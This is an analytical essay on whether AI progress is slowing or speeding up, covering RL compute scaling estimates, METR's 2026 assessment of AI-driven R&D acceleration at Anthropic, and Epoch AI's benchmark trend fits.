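Scaling up RL can be worthwhile even with a shallow slope if it adds almost nothing to total training compute. Suppose pretraining uses one unit of compute. As with the RL budgets in the previous section, a tenfold increase in RL adds little at first, raising the total from 1.01 units to 1.10. But once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total from 2 units to 11, which is 5.5 times as much. After that, each tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by nearly ten.

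By Ord's rule, each of these increases improves a model as much as tripling the number of tokens per answer. Suppose running a model over its lifetime takes 2 units. Tripling the length of its answers would add 4 units, so adding 0.09 units of RL is far better. Once RL equals pretraining, the same improvement takes 9 extra units of RL, which is more than the 4 units needed for longer answers.

But this depends on how much people use the model. If its lifetime running cost is 10 units, longer answers add 20 units, while ten times more RL still adds only 9. With these invented figures, the two options cost the same when the lifetime running cost is 4.5 units. A tenfold increase in RL could therefore make sense for a very popular model, provided the developer can pay for all of it in advance.

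Ord's evidence that developers were approaching this point is a chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4, which shows RL compute equal to pretraining compute. Some readers objected that the chart has no numbers. It can show the ratio without them, but the ratio is only as reliable as xAI's drawing and how it counted compute. In November 2025, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had probably not reached that ratio but were not far off.

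For most models, outsiders can only guess at the ratio of RL compute to pretraining compute. Epoch AI reports an estimate of about 20% for R1, compared with the 3.75% given for R1-Zero. The ratio was below 1% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and below 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. Both had also learned from reasoning written by other models, so their low ratios are a poor guide to how much RL compute o1 or o3 needed.

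Epoch AI had predicted a slowdown before Ord's essay, without using his slope. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1 and trained it with ten times as much RL compute. At that rate, RL compute would match that of the largest training runs within perhaps a year. It could then grow only as fast as total training compute, which was increasing about fourfold a year.

If RL compute grew tenfold every four months, it would go through three tenfold increases a year. At 16.5 points per tenfold increase, a score would rise by about 50 points a year. If compute grew only fourfold a year, the score would rise by about 10. In this case, RL would speed up progress temporarily, and its yearly contribution would fall by four-fifths when the cheap increases ended.

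Epoch AI said its forecast could be wrong in either direction. Developers might run out of suitable problems even sooner, or spend so much compute on experiments that they have less for the final training run. But better data and algorithms might have produced most of the gains so far, and could keep producing them after compute growth slows.

### A million times more RL

Ord's most striking claim is that it would take about 1,000,000 times more RL compute to improve a model as much as one step in the GPT series. He calls this an educated guess. It has three parts:

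| Step in the estimate | Basis |
|---|---|
| One GPT step takes about 100 times more pretraining compute | Rough pattern from GPT-1 to GPT-4 |
| 100 times more training compute is worth about 1,000 times more inference compute | Rule of thumb that Ord takes from Jones and from Epoch AI |
| 1,000 times more inference compute is worth 1,000² times more RL | Slopes of the OpenAI charts |

All three are rules of thumb, and squaring greatly magnifies any error in the exchange rate between training and inference. As explained earlier, Jones's measured rate gives 225 rather than 1,000. With that figure, Ord's method gives 225², or about 51,000 times more RL. Ord's estimate also extends the RL slope beyond the 10,000-fold range in OpenAI's charts, and applies that slope, which comes from a mathematics exam, to the general improvement between GPT models.

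The reader who had noticed the problem with the information argument expected RL to look much better in time. He argued that while RL compute was cheap, developers had little reason to spend heavily on new problems, so they increased compute faster than data. Once compute became the larger expense, they would invest more in problems, and RL's scaling slope should move closer to pretraining's. He guessed that RL would need 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude of compute as pretraining for the same gain, compared with the three times implied by Ord's estimate. A GPT-sized step would then take 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL compute.

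With Ord's own figure, the step is out of reach. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 processors. To use a million times more compute, it would have to replace each one with five data centres of the same size, and the training would use five years of the world's electricity. If RL is half of the total, a million times more RL would raise total compute only 500,000-fold, but that is also infeasible.

Ord thinks developers had already taken one such step by November 2025, increasing RL about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training compute. He expected that a further 10- to 100-fold increase in RL might bring "another jump or two in reasoning ability" beyond GPT-5, after which developers could no longer scale RL with so little added compute.

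He has softened some of his wording. In October 2025 he wrote that the field may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence effectively. When a reader questioned this, he said it sounded stronger than he had intended, and the November version says we "may be losing" this ability. He expects progress to slow, but says his main claim is that added compute will contribute less to progress than before.

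Leading models kept improving in 2026, as Epoch AI's index of capabilities shows. That alone can't refute him, because pretraining and training methods also improved.

### If the RL slope doubles

If Epoch AI is right that better methods have doubled the slope of RL since o3, a tenfold increase in RL would be worth about as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute. The 10,000 would shrink to about 100 and the million to about 1,000.

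| Starting with RL equal to pretraining | RL slope as in the o1 charts | RL slope doubled |
|---|---|---|
| RL increase worth 100 times more inference compute | 10,000× | 100× |
| RL increase for one GPT-sized step (Ord's exchange rate) | 1,000,000× | 1,000× |
| Resulting increase in total training compute for that step | 500,000× | 500× |
| Years needed if total training compute grows fourfold a year | 9.5 | 4.5 |

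So Ord's claim that RL can't deliver even one more GPT-sized step would be wrong. The step would be slow and expensive, but a developer could make it if compute kept growing at that rate. His conclusion that inference is the only form of compute scaling left would also be wrong, since extra RL would still bring worthwhile gains.

Doubling the slope wouldn't change the cost arithmetic. Once RL had caught up with pretraining, ten times more RL would still multiply the total training budget by 5.5. Progress would also still slow, as Epoch AI predicted. After RL caught up, a score would rise by about 20 points a year rather than 10, still well below the 50 points a year when RL was cheap. The Sonnet comparison would still hold for that model, though RL could account for a larger share of the gains in later ones.

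A doubled slope would be more valuable than an ordinary efficiency gain. Halving the compute needed for a given RL result helps a developer once, while doubling the slope doubles the benefit of every later tenfold increase in compute. The ScaleRL result is only weak evidence that the slope has doubled in leading models. Its curve levels off, so part of the steeper slope may reflect the model approaching its ceiling sooner.

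A shallow RL slope also doesn't imply that progress falls below its old rate. Developers can keep increasing pretraining while they use RL for skills that text doesn't teach, such as carrying out long tasks with tools. Several readers made this point, and one called the growth of RL a one-time boost on top of a pretraining trend that had only paused. Ord's outlook was gloomier because he thought pretraining had stalled as well. He estimated that it was contributing about half as much to progress as it had before GPT-4. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026, which counts against that part of his case and makes a return to roughly the earlier pace more plausible than a deeper slowdown.

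## The case that research, not added compute, sets the pace

Ord and his critics disagree about how much a developer gains by adding compute. Other researchers think the speed of finding better methods matters more, but they make opposite forecasts. Ilya Sutskever and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, think current methods will fall short however much compute developers add, so progress depends on new ideas. Others think AI has begun to speed up research. Their best evidence is a November 2026 study of Anthropic, in which METR estimates that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as before.

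### The argument that new ideas are needed

In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies could put money into a known recipe with little risk. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do, and thought the field was going back to an age of research, this time with much bigger computers.

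Sutskever's main reason is that models generalise far worse than people, meaning that less of what they learn carries over to new situations. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, but developers train models like the first, collecting every problem they can find and drilling the models on all of them. He also suspected that researchers choose RL tasks with benchmarks in mind, which would make scores rise faster than usefulness.

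LeCun objects to the design of language models. One of his arguments is that errors accumulate. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking an answer off every correct path, and the model can never get back. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

(1 − e)^n

If each token has a 0.001 chance of containing a fatal error (e = 0.001), a 1,000-token answer is correct 37% of the time and a 9,000-token answer about once in 8,000 attempts. But by the end of DeepSeek's work on R1, the model's attempts averaged about 9,000 tokens, and it solved most AIME problems. Either fatal errors are rarer than one token in 10,000, or the model corrects its mistakes. Either way, the formula sets no useful limit on what reasoning models can do.

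Yann LeCun argues that text alone can't produce human-level intelligence, because a small child takes in as much raw data as a language model, nearly all of it about the physical world. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the eyes send the brain about 2 million bytes a second, which makes roughly 10^14 bytes in total. The 15 trillion tokens used to pretrain a leading model come to about 6 × 10^13 bytes, at four bytes per token. LeCun wants models that learn from video to predict the consequences of actions. But raw bytes overstate what the child learns, because one moment's view is almost identical to the next. The argument also applies more to household robots than to mathematics and programming, where models have improved most.

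The usual reply to both men is that benchmark scores have kept rising. That is evidence against anyone who expected current methods to stall by now, but weaker evidence against Sutskever, who expects models to do well on tasks that resemble their training. To refute him, a developer would need to show models doing equally well on work that nobody had prepared them for.

It is also unclear what counts as a new idea. Training a model with RL to use a long chain of thought was new to most of the field in 2024, and Amodei's account of progress includes occasional discoveries of this kind. If AI helps researchers make such discoveries more often, the new ideas that Sutskever says the field needs could come sooner than he expects.

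### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes METR's work at the company from 12 August to 29 October. The team equalled about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, pretraining and RL efficiency, staff numbers, staff surveys and spending on AI agents, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens. The team did not try the unreleased models itself.

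The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

As Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. The estimate also depends on METR's assumptions about how difficulty is spread across the benchmark tasks. Under other assumptions, most of which fit the data about equally well, it falls between 1.1 and 2.9.

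| Estimate | Current rate compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5× |
| Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7× |
| METR, main analysis of the index | 1.9× (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other assumptions | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| METR, including other developers' models | 1.4× |
| METR, overall judgement | About 2× (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

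In a system card, a developer describes its tests of a new model. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the figure for Opus 5.5 came about six weeks before METR's report. METR's estimate is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. All three figures are based on data from the same company, so they don't independently confirm one another.

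The 1.4 is the hardest number to reconcile with the claim of a doubling. To explain it, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. An earlier analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, raised nearly the opposite possibility, that Anthropic tunes its models more to its own internal benchmarks, which would inflate their scores on Anthropic's version of the index.

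The overall judgement of about 2 also draws on evidence other than benchmarks. It compares October 2026 with March 2024 to October 2025 and applies only to well-specified tasks. Most but not all of the METR staff on the project accept it. Mowshowitz points out that the team had not expected to find much acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result.

Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Brinsa reports that the newer unreleased models made a lasting shift to a faster trend look more plausible than a one-off jump. A year of data still can't show whether a faster trend is temporary or lasting.

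### Training compute was not the cause

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but this does not mean that compute didn't matter. Compute that grows at a steady rate adds about the same number of points to the index each year, so it can make the index rise faster only if compute growth speeds up.

Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year, 6 from more compute and 4 from better methods. If it now rises by 19 and compute still adds 6, better methods must add 13. In this example, total progress is 1.9 times as fast, but progress in methods is more than three times as fast. The more compute normally contributes, the more research must have sped up to explain the result.

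Outsiders had been unable to settle this. The analysis of Mythos Preview suggested that Anthropic might have trained it with more compute than the usual trend would predict, in which case later models could return to a slower pace, but its writer found no reliable estimates of the compute used. METR had Anthropic's own figures, so its conclusion is much stronger evidence than a guess from public data.

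### How much credit AI deserves

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, without AI's contribution it would be about 1.2 times as fast (1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18). METR arrived at the 80% by judgement and calls it very uncertain. Anthropic's own staff had not agreed on a figure.

AI could plausibly speed up research by making experiments quicker to run. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI's help they now try far more of them. Staff said that AI mostly assists people and does little research entirely on its own, though there were signs that this would soon change. But another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup, and METR thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025,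 when the index began to rise faster. AI's share must have grown later, and much of the evidence from that later period comes from models that nobody outside Anthropic can test.

Employees reported far larger effects in informal polls on the company's Slack in October. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these answers little weight. Its report on a survey of AI users, METR (2026), explains how such numbers can mislead. For example, someone who has AI make 20 charts that would have taken ten hours by hand may report an enormous speedup, but if only two of the charts were worth making, the gain in value is much smaller.

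Counts of code raise similar problems. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, argues that this implies each researcher's total output more than doubled, even though coding is only part of the job. In a simple model where coding has a weight of one third in research output, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^(1/3), or 2. With a weight of one fifth, it multiplies output by only 1.5. Kwa also assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. He says others at METR disagree with him.

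Ryan Greenblatt doubts the larger claims about AI productivity gains. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he says a real fourfold gain would make AI as valuable to Anthropic as having every technical employee get through four hours of meetings, thinking and other work in each hour. He considered that very unlikely at the time.

### Experiments also need compute

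More productive researchers don't speed up progress by the same factor, because they need compute to test their ideas. Greenblatt models the relationship like this:

rate of progress in methods ∝ L^0.55 × K^0.45

L is research labour, whether people or AI do it, and K is the compute used for research and development, such as trial runs. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponents measure how much each input matters.

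| Change | Rate of progress |
|---|---|
| Labour doubles, research compute stays the same | 1.46× |
| Research compute doubles, labour stays the same | 1.37× |
| Both double | 2× |
| Labour quadruples, research compute stays the same | 2.14× |

In this model, AI has to multiply research labour by about 3.5 to double the rate of progress if research compute stays fixed. If the company also doubles research compute, doubling labour is enough.

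Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses the model to challenge METR's 80%. He argues that if AI lets researchers produce twice as many ideas, a sensible company will buy roughly twice as much compute to test them. In the model, 55% of the credit then goes to labour and 45% to research compute. Applying that split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but, Tadepalli says, not in the compute used for experiments. One researcher METR interviewed said they were now held back only by ideas and compute, and no longer by writing code.

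The argument has two weak points. Tadepalli infers the increase in research compute from Anthropic's incentives, not from figures for its experiments. He also assumes that each additional unit of compute costs the same, although Anthropic would have to buy scarce chips or take them from training and customers. But he calculates that AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of an extra unit rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling.

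The dispute is partly about what credit means. If Anthropic bought more research compute because AI had made experiments easier to set up, AI indirectly caused that increase, and METR's 80% could be right as a statement about causes. Tadepalli's split is more useful for forecasting, since a company that runs out of research compute would lose much of the gain however good its AI became. His point also weakens the contrast between research and compute, because even if better methods drive progress, finding them takes a lot of compute.

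### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR wrote a full version of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR controlled its methods and conclusions, and it could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and where the redactions mattered.

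METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make the work harder to check, but said showing what drives the speedup would give other developers a roadmap. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks".

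Anthropic's earlier disclosures are a reason to want that analysis. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

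METR's conclusion could still be right, but the redactions prevent a sceptical reader from checking the step from the index to the 80%, which is where most of the disagreement lies.

### Why well-specified tasks may mislead

The index mostly measures tasks with clear answers that a program or another model can grade, and developers mainly use RL on the same kind of task. Faster growth in the index might therefore mean that Anthropic has become better at building RL environments for gradable tasks, while its models improve more slowly at work that is hard to specify. Such work includes choosing which experiment to run next, which is central to research.

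METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration because the index focuses on checkable tasks and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The first reason is close to Sutskever's complaint about benchmarks, so METR's result can't settle the dispute between the two camps. METR also says it may have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates have risen again recently and the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. Measurement may get even harder. In a later METR study of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

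### Research agents as a use of inference compute

A research agent uses inference compute whenever it reads a paper, writes code or interprets a result. A company that runs thousands of them is scaling two of the newer axes, inference compute and the number of agents. RL contributes too, by training models to carry out long tasks. If the agents find better ways to train models, these axes speed up progress indirectly, even if customers never see any of the agents' tokens.

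AI agents could speed up progress indirectly by making training more efficient, and this could take little compute relative to training itself. Suppose 1,000 agents each write 10 million tokens a day, using a model that needs 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. Their writing would use about 7 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, which is less than 1% of a 10^26-FLOP training run. This doesn't count what they read or the experiments they run. If their work made such a training run 1% more efficient, it would save more compute than the agents used to write. The improvement would also carry over to later runs.

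Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks something like this is already happening. He says AI companies run their own AIs with perhaps 10,000 times more compute than the public does, so they can do much more with the same models. The number is a rough guess, and nobody has published data that would confirm it. METR saw how Anthropic's spending on agents had changed over time, but did not report in its public conclusions how much of the acceleration came from that spending.

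The AutoTTS experiments provide direct evidence on a small scale. Claude Code used inference compute to find rules that reduced the compute needed for later inference. However, this was one narrow problem with a quick automatic test, and research on training large models gives slower and less certain feedback.

Adding agents also has diminishing returns. In Greenblatt's model, ten times the labour with the same research compute speeds up progress only 3.5 times, and the model probably overestimates the gain from increases this large. A thousand agents may propose the same ideas or spend most of their time waiting for experiments. METR found that people still do most of the research with AI's help, which suggests that Anthropic is far from having thousands of independent AI researchers.

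Whether this could produce a lasting faster trend depends on which of two effects is larger. Better agents speed up research, which leads to better agents, but each improvement is usually harder to find than the last. Suppose one step of progress takes 12 months, and each completed step makes research 1.5 times faster. If every new step takes 1.3 times as much work as the one before, the next two steps take 10.4 and 9 months, and progress keeps accelerating. At 1.7 times as much work, they take 13.6 and 15.4 months, and progress slows down despite the better agents.

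Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss this condition in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026), a note for METR on a paper that models when the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. A doubling of Anthropic's pace shows at most that AI's help has outweighed the growing difficulty for about a year, and hiring and research compute may have helped too. The doubling doesn't show which of the two cases holds. METR did not observe strong diminishing returns, and it sees a significant risk that progress will accelerate further.

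## Did progress speed up, and on which tasks?

Public benchmark scores cover many developers and a longer period than METR's study, which covers one company over about a year. The scores show that progress in mathematics and programming sped up during 2024 and has continued at a faster but fairly steady rate since. Models are also getting better at work that a program can't score, but few tests of such work go back far enough to show whether the pace has changed.

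### How to measure progress over several years

A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because early models score near zero on hard benchmarks and later models soon score near 100% on easy ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this by combining many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 of them and reports that 264 models have a score.

Indexes of this kind assume that each model has one underlying ability and each test has its own difficulty:

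expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the model's ability, b is the ability at which a model would score 50%, and a sets how sharply the score rises around that point. Suppose a test has b = 150 and a = 0.2 (invented values). A model with an ability of 150 would score 50%, one with 160 would score 88% and one with 170 would score 98%. Near the top, a small error in the test score means a large error in the estimated ability. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives an example from a simplified model of the ECI. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4.

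The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score is scaled relative to those two. One point therefore means little by itself, but points gained per year are comparable between periods.

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. Time horizons have grown exponentially, so researchers usually fit trends to their logarithm, which makes a constant doubling time a straight line.

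### Eight curves for four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in four measures. Two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The third was a mathematics index that Epoch AI built from several benchmarks, including FrontierMath and a practice version of AIME. The last was an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual data sets. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure:

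| Curve | How the measure changes over time |
|---|---|
| Straight line | Rises by the same amount every year |
| Reasoning split | Follows one line for reasoning models and another for the rest, with different levels and slopes |
| Piecewise line | Follows a straight line that may change slope once |
| Log-augmented line | Speeds up, but more and more gently |
| Quadratic | The yearly gain grows by a constant amount |
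| Power law | Speeds up at a pace set by a fitted exponent |
| Exponential | The yearly gain grows by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | Speeds up so strongly that it would become infinite on a particular date |

A more flexible curve will usually fit past data better even if it predicts badly, so Epoch AI tested the curves on later data. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to scores up to June 2024 and predicted the scores that followed, then repeated this, adding one more observation each time. It had decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the next six months.

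Companies now release models more often, which can look like faster progress, so Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways. One version included only models that set a record, and another included only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used daily values. The broad conclusions were the same in all four.

Progress sped up on three of the four measures, and fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started at a higher level than the others and then improved two to three times as fast. But several of the accelerating curves predicted individual measures almost as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate. The study is better evidence that progress sped up than of how it did.

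The split between reasoning and non-reasoning models also benefits from hindsight, because Epoch AI chose it after the reasoning models had done well. Someone fitting curves in early 2024 couldn't have known that a new class of models was coming.

Scores on WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools, conditions that recent RL training has not focused on. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so a change in slope would be hard to detect.

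If the WeirdML result is real, automatic scoring alone doesn't produce faster progress, because a program can score WeirdML as easily as other programming tasks. The difference may come from what developers train for, or from how much a model gains from tools and repeated attempts.

### Fourteen points a year

In September 2026, Epoch AI updated the ECI part of this analysis. Among models that set a record when they came out, reasoning models had improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

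The two fitted lines make it possible to separate the jump from the faster trend:

| Date | Non-reasoning trend | Reasoning trend | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | 132.6 | 137.3 | 4.7 |
| 13 February 2025 | 135.3 | 143.3 | 8.0 |
| 28 May 2026 | 143.5 (extended) | 161.5 | 18.0 |

The initial jump of 4.7 points equaled about nine months of progress at the old rate. By May 2026, the steeper slope had added another 13.3 points, far more than the jump. This assumes that non-reasoning models would have kept improving at their old rate for 15 months beyond the last data point.

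Epoch AI stopped that line at GPT-4.5 because it treats every later model as a reasoning model. This is a simplification, since some developers kept releasing models that answer without a long chain of thought, and many of those were also trained with RL.

In November 2026, Epoch AI began calculating the ECI with a Bayesian model, which estimates a range of plausible values for each ability and difficulty instead of a single best value. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the new method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and lets researchers compare models directly. The summary does not mention any change in the trend. The rate of 14 points a year comes from the old method and could shift somewhat when fitted to the new scores, particularly if the scores of early models with few test results change. But a doubling of the index's slope is a large effect, and a change in how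 Epoch AI calculates uncertainty is not by itself a reason to expect it to disappear.

### Shorter doubling times

Time horizons have also grown faster, but the doubling time depends heavily on where the fit begins. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives these figures:

| Models included in the fit | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | About 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× |
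| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17× |

Version 1.1 changed the measured pace even for the same models. METR's earlier figures, which Epoch AI reproduces in an analysis of data up to December 2025, put GPT-4 at 5.4 minutes and GPT-5 at 137 minutes. Version 1.1 puts them at 3.5 and 214 minutes, which shortens the doubling time between them from about 187 days to about 148.

A later correction had less effect. In March 2026, METR changed its modelling assumptions, which cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. If the full 20% cut applied only to the newest models, it would lengthen an 89-day doubling time measured over two years to about 93 days.

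The bigger problem is that the tasks are too short to measure the best models reliably. In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimated from other benchmarks that Mythos might have a horizon of about 40 hours, while the longest task in METR's suite takes 30 hours. METR's tests can therefore no longer show whether the leading models are still on the 2024 trend.

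Requiring a higher success rate gives shorter time horizons, which stay within the measurable range for longer. Todd notes that Claude Opus 4.6 could do 14-hour tasks 50% of the time, but reached 80% only on one-hour tasks. In May 2026, AISI estimated that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. That is slower than the 89-day doubling time, so it gives no sign of a further speedup. However, the two figures use different success rates and cover different periods.

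### Did the change come before o1?

The speedup may have started before OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to the record-setting ECI scores, using data up to December 2025, and found that a change of slope on 8 April 2024 fitted best. Progress rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% interval for the date of the change runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, which is entirely before o1-preview's release.

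Reasoning models could still have caused the change, even though the April date is before their release. Epoch AI required the two lines to meet at the break, which can make a sudden jump look like an earlier change of slope. In the September 2026 analysis, the reasoning line starts 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line and rises about 7.8 points a year faster. Extended backwards, it crosses the non-reasoning line in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model came out. A method that allows no jump will tend to put the break near that crossing, or between it and September 2024, so the April date is compatible with a change that happened in September.

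In the same analysis, Epoch AI found a later speedup in METR's data, where time horizons began to grow about 40% faster in October 2024, just after the release of o1-preview.

The scores of non-reasoning models are better evidence than the April date that something else was also happening. The best non-reasoning score on the ECI barely rose between March 2023 (GPT-4, 126.2) and February 2024 (Claude 3 Opus, 126.5). A year later, GPT-4.5 scored 137.6. That is a gain of about 11 points in a year, not far below the 14 points a year for reasoning models. The non-reasoning average of 6 points a year combines almost no progress in the first year with rapid progress in the second.

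There are several possible explanations:

- GPT-4 was unusually far ahead. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes its stay at the top of the ECI as a record. If other developers needed a year to catch up, the old trend looks too flat because it starts from an exceptional model.
- Developers may have used RL on checkable tasks before they trained models to write long chains of thought. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, was already strong at programming, but Anthropic has not published how much RL contributed.
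- Better training data may have helped all models, whether or not they reasoned at length.
- Progress may have sped up gradually, with no break at all. In its analysis of the April break, Epoch AI did not compare its two lines with smooth exponential growth.

Timing can rule out some causes, since a method that no leading model had used before September 2024 can't have produced gains that appeared in June 2024. But a release date is a poor guide to when a developer began using a method. OpenAI had to train o1 before releasing it and may have applied parts of the technique to other models. Timing also can't separate the effects of changes that arrived together. As Epoch AI points out, developers used more inference compute, more RL and long chains of thought within the same few months.

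Pairs of models that share the same pretraining are more informative. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, so the difference between them comes from later training and the longer reasoning that this training made useful. V3 has an ECI of 133.1 and R1 has 139.7. DeepSeek released R1 less than a month after V3, but the gain of 6.6 points equals about a year of progress at the old rate. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 5.5 points more than the original Kimi K2. But an early thinking version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only about one point more than the ordinary version, though both scores are quite uncertain.

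These pairs are good evidence that training models to reason caused much of the one-off jump, but weaker evidence that it caused the steeper trend. To show the latter, researchers would need similar pairs from several years, with the gap growing over time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Instant might be such a pair. In spring 2026 they scored 158.7 and 143.6, a gap of 15 points, and Instant's score is almost exactly what the old non-reasoning trend would have reached by then. But Instant may be a smaller model, in which case the gap has little to do with reasoning.

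### Do the gains carry over to other tasks?

The three measures that sped up consist mostly of mathematics and programming tasks, where RL works best. Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested whether training on these tasks also improves other skills. They trained two open models, Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. They also trained a second version of Qwen with 5,000 coding problems added.

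Qwen and Gemma both improved at mathematics. On many other tasks, one improved and the other got worse, even though they were trained on the same data. Adding the coding problems improved Qwen's programming but didn't help on every task. A developer can't assume that a model with better mathematics scores has also improved at planning or general knowledge.

Their theory that RL shifts a model between strategies can explain both outcomes. Suppose a model uses strategy A 50% of the time on a new task, B 30% and C 20%. Training on mathematics then strengthens A and B until the model stops using C. In the simplest version of the theory, the ratio between A and B stays the same, so their shares rise to 62.5% and 37.5%.

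| Strategies that work on the new task | Success before RL | Success after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Only A | 50% | 62.5% |
| B and C | 50% | 37.5% |
| Only C | 20% | 0% |

The example assumes that the model always carries out a suitable strategy correctly, which real models don't.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues also trained both models to imitate 40,000 worked solutions from a larger Qwen model, which damaged other skills more than RL did. Gemma got worse on every kind of task outside mathematics, while Qwen still improved on some knowledge and planning tests, probably because the solutions came from a similar model. The researchers theorize that RL strengthens every strategy that works, while imitation strengthens only the ones in the examples.

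Leading developers train on a much wider range of tasks than this, so their models may lose less. But the experiments suggest that to improve a model at some kind of work, developers need to include that work in its training.

For work without a single correct answer, developers can use rubrics. An expert writes a list of criteria, and another model awards points for each one. A rubric for a legal memo might give four points for finding the relevant statute, three for answering the main counterargument and three for citing only real cases. A memo that earns seven of the ten points gets a reward of 0.7, which the RL algorithm can use just as it uses a score of 0 or 1.

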